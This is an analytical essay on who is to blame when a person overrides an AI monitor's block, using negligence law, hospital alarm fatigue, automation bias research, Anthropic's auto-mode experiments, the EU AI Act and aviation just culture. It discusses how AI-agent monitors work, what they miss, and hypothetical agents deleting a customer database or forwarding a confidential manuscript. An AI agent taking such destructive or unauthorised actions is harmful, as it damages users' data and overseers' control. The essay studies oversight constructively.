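In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand ruled on a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. He reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

negligent if cost of precaution < probability × loss

Courts use the formula more as a way of thinking than as a calculation, because the numbers are seldom known. With a monitor, some of them can be estimated.

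Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes, costing $20, to check properly whether a flagged action is dangerous, and the possible loss is the $50,000 database. A flag from the fast filter is right only 0.55% of the time, but the expected loss is still about $270, so the check is worth more than thirteen times its cost. For a block from the full system, the expected loss is about $4,700.

Checking all 8,540 of the fast filter's flags would take about 1,420 hours, or 36 weeks of full-time work. It seems absurd to call an engineer negligent for not doing that on top of their job.

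Both results can hold because they concern different decisions. Checking all 8,540 flags would cost about $171,000 and could prevent up to $2.3 million in losses, if every dangerous action would cost $50,000 and every check worked. So it may well be negligent for the company to leave the flags unchecked. But a check costs $20 only while the engineer has ten minutes to spare. After the first few dozen checks, the engineer has no spare time left, and only the company can add more by hiring reviewers. If the 100,000 actions took place within a month, it would need about nine full-time reviewers.

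A cheaper option is to check only the full system's 441 blocks, which would take about 74 hours, cost $8,800, and still find 41 or 42 of the 50 dangers. Checking the fast filter's other flags would cost another $162,000 and find about five more, at roughly $31,000 each. The extra checking is worthwhile if each danger would destroy a $50,000 database, but not if the typical loss is $10,000. A nightly backup might cost less than either kind of check and would make most deletions harmless.

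Under this test, the engineer has a more modest duty, which is to read every warning and investigate when the text points to something serious. Checking 61 prompts for ten minutes each would have taken more than ten hours, longer than the working day. Reading each one for ten seconds would have taken about ten minutes and cost about 33 cents per warning. If the block said only "Allow this command?", an engineer following this policy could have let the command through. If it named the customer database, the engineer should have stopped, and the four-second response suggests that they didn't even read the warning properly.

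### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

These calculations treat the reviewer's attention as constant, but false alarms reduce it. After many false or trivial alarms, people respond more weakly and slowly to new ones. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospital researchers have studied it most closely.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of dangerous heart rhythm against heart tracings, blood pressure and medical records, and found that 88.8% were false.

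This figure is the share of alarms that were false, though the study calls it a false positive rate, so the predictive value is about 11%. That happens to be close to the 9.4% estimated for Claude Code's full system. The predictive value varied widely by type of alarm. About two thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were real, against 3% of those for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. Some correct alarms were also of little use. Leaving aside one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors raised 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm, but only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment.

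One patient accounted for 45.2% of the 12,671 alarms. The signal from some of this patient's electrodes was too weak for the monitor to read reliably, although another electrode's signal was strong enough. A hospital-wide average would badly misstate what this patient's nurse, or a nurse three beds away, had learned to expect from the alarms.

Blame also depends on what caused the excess alarms. The manufacturer's software did not use all the available electrodes. The hospital had changed the alert for one rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment, from a silent message to an audible alarm, and it went off 4,361 times. The staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker mode for only a third of patients with pacemakers, and one patient set off 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the limits. If an AI monitor has been sending an engineer large numbers of false blocks,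 the investigator should likewise find out who could have changed the settings, since it may have been the engineer.

Drew and colleagues also describe a widely reported death in 2010. A patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

In 2013, the year of the alarm study, UCSF staff gave a patient 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one, as UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) recounts. The 16-year-old boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived, according to WGBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016).

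The software had produced alerts about the order. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety site, puts much of the blame on advice from the doctor's colleagues to "just ignore the alerts". They had a reason for this advice, since even routine Tylenol for a feverish child set off an alert, according to *The Doctor*, a chapter of The Digital Doctor by the UCSF physician Robert Wachter. Wachter's account in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) adds that the system could not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. The doctor's override is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because careful colleagues were dismissing the same kind of alert all day.

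The nurse's position was different from the doctor's, because 39 pills are a visible danger. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose struck the nurse as large. The nurse thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode instead. The scan confirmed 39 pills because that was the number in the order. The visible danger makes the nurse's decision stronger evidence of fault than the doctor's click, but the scan's confirmation removes much of that difference. Investigators who check what was on the screen should also check what else led the person to believe that all was well.

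Bad overrides can still harm patients. In the Boston intensive care units where clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides of several types and judged 81.6% appropriate. When the patient then received the drug, a definite or possible injury followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all were possible injuries, which could have had another cause. But the reviewers who looked for injuries did not know how the pharmacists had judged each override, so hindsight is unlikely to explain the difference.

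### Telling fatigue from bad judgment

A person who overrode a good warning may blame alarm fatigue, but an override rate alone cannot show whether that is true. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure fatigue, which it did by the number of alerts. Only three of the 22 reported how often overrides were appropriate.

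Ray and colleagues propose detecting alert fatigue by looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a heavier workload. They have not yet tested this measure. They also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Someone worn down by alerts should override all types at similar rates, while someone who overrides one type much more often may be misjudging it, perhaps because the warning is badly written.

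An override log can help show why an engineer let dangerous actions through. Suppose the engineer stopped eight of ten dangerous actions in the first month and two of ten in the sixth, while the number of blocks per day tripled. That supports a claim of fatigue and implicates whoever let the number of blocks triple. If the engineer overrode every block from the first day, fatigue is a poor explanation. If they stopped suspicious network requests throughout but allowed every deletion, they were probably mistaken about deletions.

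### Do better warnings help?

If false alarms cause people to miss real ones, removing the false alarms should make people safer. The best evidence for this comes from a trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units between September 2018 and September 2019. The units switched, in random order, to software that showed alerts only for drug combinations that are especially risky in intensive care. After adjustment for differences between the units and patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the tailored alerts.

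That is a good result for a change that made the software show fewer warnings, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about fatigue. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial added warnings in the other four. The trial also counted risky combinations rather than injured patients.

A 2025 trial in five Saudi hospitals tested whether showing staff warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, helps patients. The warning software ran on every ward, but staff saw its alerts only after their ward switched over, which happened in random order. Critical Care Reviews, summarising results for 60,055 patients, reports that 3.2% died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After the researchers adjusted for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. Because the trial ran through the Covid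 pandemic, that result depends heavily on the adjustment. More patients in the alert group also had a cardiac or respiratory emergency call or needed new kidney treatment.

The behaviour figures are more relevant to blame. Nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one, but only 14.4% of those patients received intravenous fluids within twelve hours, compared with 6.8% where the alert stayed hidden. An acknowledgement in a log may therefore be evidence that someone saw a warning, but not that it changed what they did, and sometimes the warning shouldn't have changed what they did.

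The hidden alerts are worth copying. A company could hide an AI monitor's warnings from some teams, show them to others, and compare the damage. This would show how much damage the warnings prevented, which neither the error rates nor the override log can show. Hiding warnings would be hard to justify for monitors that guard against severe harm, but most blocked actions in ordinary coding work don't risk severe harm.

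### From hospital alarms to AI monitors

Medication alerts are the closest parallel to an AI monitor's blocks. In both cases, software interrupts a person's task, most interruptions are unnecessary, and one click dismisses them. Anthropic says it built auto mode because of "approval fatigue". Engineers are probably prone to this fatigue, as doctors, nurses and pharmacists are, though the size of the effect may differ from that in hospitals.

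The engineer's critics have a stronger case when a warning is easy to check. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its monitor had let through, it found that the monitor had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Users know what they meant, so when a prompt amounts to "did you ask for this?", they can check in seconds, and under the Hand test there is little excuse for not doing so. A doctor facing an alert about two drugs seldom has such a quick check.

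Other differences favour the engineer. A nurse can often see at once that an alarm is false by looking at the patient, while an engineer may have to read a long chain of commands and work out which system they would reach. Hospital reviewers could also judge overrides against medical guidelines, and reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected agreed very well with one another. An investigator of an AI accident would have to write such criteria, for example whether the action was reversible and whether the user had named its target, and should do so before looking at the disputed override.

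Auto mode also involves people in a way that has no counterpart on a hospital ward. A user who is alerted only after three blocks in a row is interrupted less often and should suffer less fatigue. But the 9.4% figure does not apply to these alerts. Three blocks in a row could mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous, or that the monitor has misunderstood one harmless task three times. Anthropic has published no predictive value for these alerts, and a court would need one to judge someone for overriding them.

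Monitors also change faster than people's habits. The published rates are for a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a developer can alter them at any time by changing the model or the threshold. An engineer who learned from months of false blocks that the monitor is usually wrong may still believe this after an update has made it usually right. Overriding the new version is then a mistake, but whether the engineer deserves blame depends largely on whether anyone told them the monitor had improved.

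## Judging whether the person could have acted on the warning

Even a warning that deserved attention counts against someone only if they could have acted on it. An investigator can test this with five questions. Asking them in order saves work, because if the person never saw the warning, the investigator doesn't need to ask whether they had the authority to obey it. A "no" also points to someone else whose choices need examining.

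| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | If not, whose choices to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person see the warning? | Display and response times, what else was on the screen, camera footage in vehicles | Whoever designed the display or decided who receives warnings |
| Did they understand it? | The exact text, training records, whether colleagues who read the same text can say what would happen | Whoever wrote the text or trained the person |
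| Did they have time? | Any deadline, the gap between warning and harm, the other work due in that hour | Whoever set the pace of work |
| Did they have authority to stop? | Access rights, written instructions, what happened to people who stopped work before | The person's managers |
| Did they have a workable alternative? | The options on offer, and a test of what each would have led to | Whoever designed the options |

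The questions follow two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility, as Faas, Uth and colleagues explain in *Don't blame me* (2026). The person must have understood the situation well enough, and their conduct must have contributed to the harm. The questions about seeing and understanding the warning cover what the person knew, while those about time, authority and alternatives cover whether they could have changed the outcome.

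Even if a machine's warning came too late, the person may have had time to act on another sign of danger. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the last seconds before the 2018 Uber crash. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for 4.1 seconds, and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. That warning left the driver no time to act. But the driver's job was to watch the road, and they had been looking down for the last six seconds. Someone watching the road might have braked without any warning. In the driver's defence, Uber expected them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake without touching either, and they had not needed to operate the car for 19 minutes.

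People can also have formal authority to override a system but risk serious consequences for using it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) mentions doctors who risk a reputation as "overprescribers", professional sanctions and even the loss of their licence if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing. An investigator who read only the job description would conclude that such a doctor was free to disagree, so it is more revealing to find out what happened to the last person who did.

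In the invented case, most of the answers suggest that the engineer could have acted on the warning. The prompt was on the screen, since the engineer answered it. There was no time limit, because the block held the command until someone responded. The engineer was entitled to say no, and doing so would have saved the database. Whether the engineer understood the warning is still an open question, and it depends on the wording and on how much of it a person takes in at the 61st prompt of the day.

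### Automation complacency and automation bias

People tend to check a machine less when it has usually been right, which psychologists call automation complacency. Automation bias is the related habit of relying on a machine's cues, or on the absence of a cue, instead of checking the evidence.

In one of the founding experiments, in 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a simulator an engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only 25% made the same mistake. Following a wrong cue is an error of commission. An error of omission happens when the person does nothing because the machine gives no alert, as when a pilot flying on autopilot fails to correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

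Some researchers argue that people make these errors because they save mental effort by letting the cue stand in for their own search. Others blame overtrust, meaning more trust than the machine's performance justifies. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, explains both complacency and bias in terms of attention. Complacency arises when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An engineer who is writing code while an agent keeps asking for permission is in this situation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the review also found that bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supplying analysis.

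A later review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in single tasks such as reading heart tracings, so doing one thing at a time does not reliably prevent it. Experience does not reliably prevent it either. Wrong advice from software made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and in a 1998 study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. An employer who argues that a ten-year veteran should have known better is therefore assuming that experience protects against automation bias, which it may not.

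An override is harder to judge because the engineer received conflicting cues from two machines. By overriding the block, the engineer rejected the monitor's cue and followed the agent's. The reason could be automation bias towards the agent or distrust of a monitor that had given false alarms all morning, and an override log records both in the same way.

### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues, in the journal Philosophy & Technology, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence that was available. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

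They illustrate the weak form with an experiment on 120 final-year medical students who used simulated prescribing software. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3% compared with no advice. One reason was that the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

The strong form appears in a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they gave up their own assessment for the AI's, which made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as bias, but by that standard an expert who deferred twice for the same reasons could be called biased one time and not the other, depending only on the result. For assigning blame,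 it is better to ask what the expert knew about the AI's reliability on that kind of sample.

Their own example of a loan officer does address this question. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. The AI rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the AI learned from data with too few people in this kind of work, but follows the rating anyway because the AI has usually been right. Lack of confidence does not excuse the officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

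Jovchevski and colleagues say that weak bias implies negligence because the person should have known better and been more careful. They describe strong bias as epistemic deference, which means treating the machine's judgment as more authoritative than one's own because it comes from the machine. A court would probably not need this distinction, because someone who reads contrary evidence and ignores it can also be negligent, and their carelessness is easier to prove than that of someone who never looked.

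The account's limit is more useful to a defendant, because an error counts as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible in practice. Evidence is not accessible in practice if poor design or workload makes checking it unreasonably difficult. Errors that result from an unreasonable workload or a lack of time are therefore not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this limit to Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Reports describe analysts who approved targets after a few seconds. The researchers argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias.

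But the test for accessible evidence is also strict, because it covers whatever a person with the right expertise could recognise "with optimal cognitive effort". Nobody makes an optimal effort sixty times a day, and negligence law asks only for reasonable care. An investigator who borrows the distinction should use a lower standard.

Experimenters tell weak from strong bias by watching whether people try to verify the cue. A log can capture the same behaviour if it records whether the engineer expanded the full command, opened the list of affected files or ran a query on the database. If the engineer went ahead after four seconds without clicking on anything, that would point to the weak form. If they had opened the details and still gone ahead, the log could not show whether they deferred to the agent or had a good reason to think the monitor was wrong. Asking the engineer for a one-line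 reason at the time would help distinguish the two.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) includes an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

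Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Adding a person to the monitor would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

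Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Yet they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so people evidently can say no to the agent. A plan gives them something they can judge, and they see it once instead of dozens of times. Attention isn't the only thing that affects these rates, though. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

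The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about blame:

- The testers had no stake in the code. An engineer whose own customer database is at risk may look harder, although the testers' knowledge that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.
- The dangerous command appeared in an ordinary approval prompt with no warning attached. The result therefore shows how often people spot a danger unaided, not how often they override a block.
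- Anthropic does not say how it decided when the command would appear. If people who click quickly also reached more prompts, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect who they were and not how tired they had become.
- The company published the figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is also imperfect. Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged some sessions from May and June 2026 for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so people who approve commands by hand may do different work.

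With these figures, we can recalculate what one bad approval proves. Someone who never checks would approve the planted command every time. The testers approved it 86.4% of the time:

likelihood ratio = 100 / 86.4 ≈ 1.16

If one reviewer in five never checks, seeing a reviewer approve such a command raises the probability that this reviewer never checks from 20% to about 22%. After 50 prompts, when about 95% of testers approved the command, someone who never checks is only 1.05 times as likely to approve it as a tester, and the probability rises to just under 21%. A single approval of a dangerous command, without a warning, is therefore not enough to tell a person who never checks from an ordinary tester.

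### Is a common lapse blameworthy?

If most people make the same lapse, that is some reason not to blame any one of them. Blame requires a fair chance to do better, and if 86 people in 100 fail at a task, the task is more likely to be at fault than any one person's character. But a common lapse can still deserve blame, because a whole group can be careless. The likelihood ratio only compares a person with other people, not with how careful people ought to be.

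A well-known American court case on this point also involved missed warnings. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and two barges sank. A government station broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three of their masters testified that they had heard forecasts. The masters of the Hooper and the Montrose heard nothing, because the only radios on board were their personal sets, which did not work properly.

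The owner argued that it had no duty to provide radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judgment, Coxe (1931) found that coastal tugs almost universally carried them and held the owner to that practice. On appeal, in *The Tj Hooper*, Learned Hand (1932) found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so there was no general custom. Hand, who framed the negligence formula 15 years later, still upheld the ruling. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

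Under the rule in that case, an engineer who clicked yes on an approval prompt can't escape blame merely by showing that 86% of people would have done the same. The figure is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but a court may still decide that reasonable care requires more.

The engineer can reasonably reply, however, that the fault in 1928 lay with the tug owner, who had the duty to supply the radios. Neither judge blamed the masters for missing forecasts they had no means of hearing. Coxe found nothing wrong with the masters' navigation. The barometer had been normal and the weather fair when they passed the breakwater, and the charge of negligence "must necessarily fail" unless the tugs had a duty to carry working radios.

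The same judgment describes how Captain Fowler, master of one of the lost barges, noticed before departure that it was overloaded. He protested to the owner's representative, who ignored him, and he had no power to act himself. Coxe found the barge unseaworthy and allowed the cargo owners' claims against its owner.

Hand also stressed that a tug could get an adequate radio at small cost, but no company can buy an engineer the ability to read the sixtieth prompt as freshly as the first. A company can instead buy a monitor, send fewer prompts or require a second reviewer for deletions. If most people fail at a task under the conditions the company has set, the duty of care may therefore fall on whoever set those conditions. Since August 2026, it has also become harder for a deployer to say that it believed manual approval would catch dangerous commands.

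Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which does not fully reflect its own data. The advice may be sound, since reviewing one important change carefully is different from clicking through fifty prompts. But a deployer that passes it on without reducing the other prompts is asking its engineers to do something that about 83% of testers failed to do, even early in a session.

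This reply protects the engineer only if the conditions explain the lapse. It is much weaker if the screen showed a warning that the command would delete the live customer database. The testers saw no such warning, so their results don't show that most people would ignore one.

### When the choices are restricted

A person may have understood a warning in time and still have had no real choice. Faas and colleagues tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. They had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced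 a failure.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood less. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The number of actions did not change how responsible participants thought the developer was, even though those with one action felt less responsible themselves.

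The restrictions improved decisions only when they removed the choice. Participants with a single option chose correctly more often than the rest, but those with two did no better than those with six. This is awkward for anyone who wants a human overseer both to make the system safer and to take responsibility for it.

Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice. A designer could add one to an approval screen to make the decision look free in the log. For example, a screen may offer "Continue" and "Cancel", but if cancelling loses a day's work and the person can't pause to ask a colleague, "Cancel" may be a pseudo-choice. An investigator should therefore test what each option would have led to.

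The study measured only how responsible people felt. Its participants were online volunteers without expertise in flying drones, and no real drone could crash. Still, if two options make people feel as responsible as six do, an engineer may sincerely accept blame for a decision that the system had largely made for them. The options on the screen are therefore better evidence of what the engineer could have done than an apology in the incident report.

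### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act turns several of the five questions into legal requirements. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Like the Act's logging rules, Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet.

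These duties fall on companies. Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to understand and stop the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint suitable overseers and give them the necessary support. Neither article makes the individual overseer liable for failing to notice something. A company that cites Article 14 to blame its engineer misapplies it, because an overseer's inability to understand or stop the system is evidence against the provider or the deployer.

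Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides duties. Only providers have an explicit duty concerning automation bias, but deployers control many of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. A provider can design a clear screen but can't stop a deployer from giving one person three hundred cases a day. They argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes, and that this follows from reading Articles 14 and 26 together. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

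Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as only a duty to notify. A line in the manual saying that people tend to over-rely on AI would technically make overseers aware of the problem without changing what they do at the sixtieth prompt. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that oversight must be effective, so the measures have to make over-reliance less likely. But a provider can overdo this, for example with a system that casts doubt on its own output so often that overseers reject good decisions. That would harm the deployer and the people affected by those decisions.

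Proving automation bias is the hardest part. One bad decision rarely shows it, because establishing a bias normally takes many decisions, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. In some cases nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been, as when an overseer has to judge whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions overseers received and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. The engineer's four-second answer would be one such sign, but a month of four-second answers would be much better evidence, and would also raise the question of why no manager had noticed.

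Approving each step may be the wrong way to oversee AI agents. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that checking every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They propose that people do more of the oversight beforehand, by setting the agent's goals, limits and conditions for calling a human, and then revise these after inspecting what it did. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Whether the leader foresaw that message matters less than whether their instructions protected confidentiality and whether the leader checked the agent's work often enough for the risks involved.

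Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. The research leader must explain and justify the instructions even if they did nothing wrong, but blaming them requires a further argument. An investigator can take the same approach and ask the five questions about an earlier decision. In the invented case, whoever gave the agent its broad permissions probably had time to think, the authority to refuse and an obvious alternative, which was to grant narrower permissions. If they could have known that the agent might delete a database, the answers may count more heavily against them than against the engineer.

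## Separating blameworthy overrides from ordinary error: lessons from aviation

Aviation separates finding out what happened in an accident from deciding whose fault it was, two jobs that the same people usually do when a company investigates its own accident. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes preventing accidents the sole objective of a safety investigation. Prosecutors and courts may still look for fault, but in a separate inquiry. France's investigation authority, the BEA, follows the same rule. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), about the loss of Air France flight 447, begins with a notice that the BEA's investigations "are not intended to apportion blame or liability".

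The separation exists because investigators depend on frank witnesses. A pilot who expects their words to be read out in court has good reason to say little, and other crews may then face the same danger.

Cockpit voice recorders raise the same problem because they record everything the pilots say, including private talk. Under Annex 13, states may not release these recordings, or witness statements, for purposes other than the investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. EU law contains a similar balancing test. A court that wants a recording must therefore give a reason for releasing it.

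The United States goes further with the reports themselves, barring any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report from evidence in a civil suit for damages. The NTSB applies this bar to its own report, which includes its conclusions about the probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. A jury may thus learn how fast the aircraft was flying but not what the NTSB thinks caused the crash. The NTSB also publishes a transcript of the relevant parts of the voice recording. A judge can let a party have more only after reviewing the additional material privately and finding that a fair trial requires it.

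Under a similar rule, the court in the invented case could consider the text of the block and the four seconds the engineer took to override it, but not the safety team's opinion that the engineer should have stopped.

### Protected reporting and just culture

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

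The United States responded by starting the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before sharing what it learns. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so a similar scheme for AI agents would help a colleague who overrode a block, noticed the mistake in time and reported it, but not the engineer who lost the database.

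EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain events within 72 hours, and protects those who do under a principle called "just culture". Front-line staff should not be punished for acts, omissions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of their reports. Subject to national criminal law, states may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it.

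This protection covers ordinary carelessness but not wilful misconduct. It also does not apply when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and profoundly fails to take the care the situation evidently demands, causing foreseeable damage or seriously threatening safety.

By this standard, the wording of the warning matters more than the four seconds. If the screen showed only "Allow this command?", the risk to the database was not obvious, and a hasty yes would be an ordinary error. If the warning stated that the command would delete the live customer database, the risk was obvious. An employer would still have to show that the engineer seriously disregarded the risk, which is hard if the engineer never read the warning. In either case, the company may have to compensate its customers, because just culture limits punishment but doesn't remove the duty to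 compensate people for a mistake.

### Reason's culpability questions

The regulation does not explain how a manager should tell an ordinary error from gross negligence. The British psychologist James Reason had proposed a method in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). It is a series of questions, and the most serious possibilities come first:

| Question | What the answer suggests | The engineer in the invented case |
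|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and the harm? | If so, sabotage | Intended the override, but not the loss of the database |
| Had the person taken alcohol or drugs? | If so, substance abuse, with some mitigation if they were taking medicine for an illness | Nothing suggests it |
| Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? | If so, possibly recklessness, provided that the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct | Depends on the company's rules |
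| Would a comparable person have done the same? | If not, possibly negligence, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the difference | Requires a test with other engineers |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | If so, retraining or counselling, though the error itself remains blameless | The override log may show one |

The third question can shift blame from the engineer to the company. Suppose the company required engineers to investigate every block before overriding it. Nobody could have done that for 61 prompts in one working day. In Reason's terms, breaking such a rule is a system-induced violation. Reading a warning takes only seconds, so an engineer who knowingly ignored a rule to read every one would be much harder to defend.

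The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person with someone from the same line of work, with similar training and experience, and consider whether the substitute would probably have behaved differently, given what people could see at the time. If not, Reason argues, blaming the individual mainly hides the weaknesses of the system.

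Investigators usually have to imagine the substitute, but with software they can run the test. They would recruit engineers from similar jobs who haven't heard about the accident, give them sixty prompts like the ones the engineer saw that day, and then show them the block with its original text. If 17 out of 20 override it, the true rate among such engineers is probably between 62% and 97%, and the override was an ordinary response to that screen. If only two of the 20 override it, the range is about 1% to 32%, and the engineer's override needs an explanation.

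Reason also suggests an easier version, asking colleagues whether they could be sure that they would not have made the same mistake. But the colleagues already know about the lost database, and few people like to admit that they would have lost it too. Anthropic's experiment, in which 86.4% of testers approved a planted dangerous command, comes closer to a real substitution test. However, it didn't include the warning, so it can't settle whether an engineer who saw one was to blame.

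The result of the substitution test can depend on who the substitutes are. Engineers from the same team may all have learned from the same manager to click through blocks, in which case the engineer will pass because the others would have done the same. That is the right result for the engineer, since one person doesn't deserve punishment for what the whole team was taught. But it doesn't clear the manager, because a common practice can still be careless, as Learned Hand held in the T.J. Hooper tugboat case.

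### Air France 447

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots to fly the Airbus A330. At 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot in the right seat took the controls and raised the nose. The other copilot saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend.

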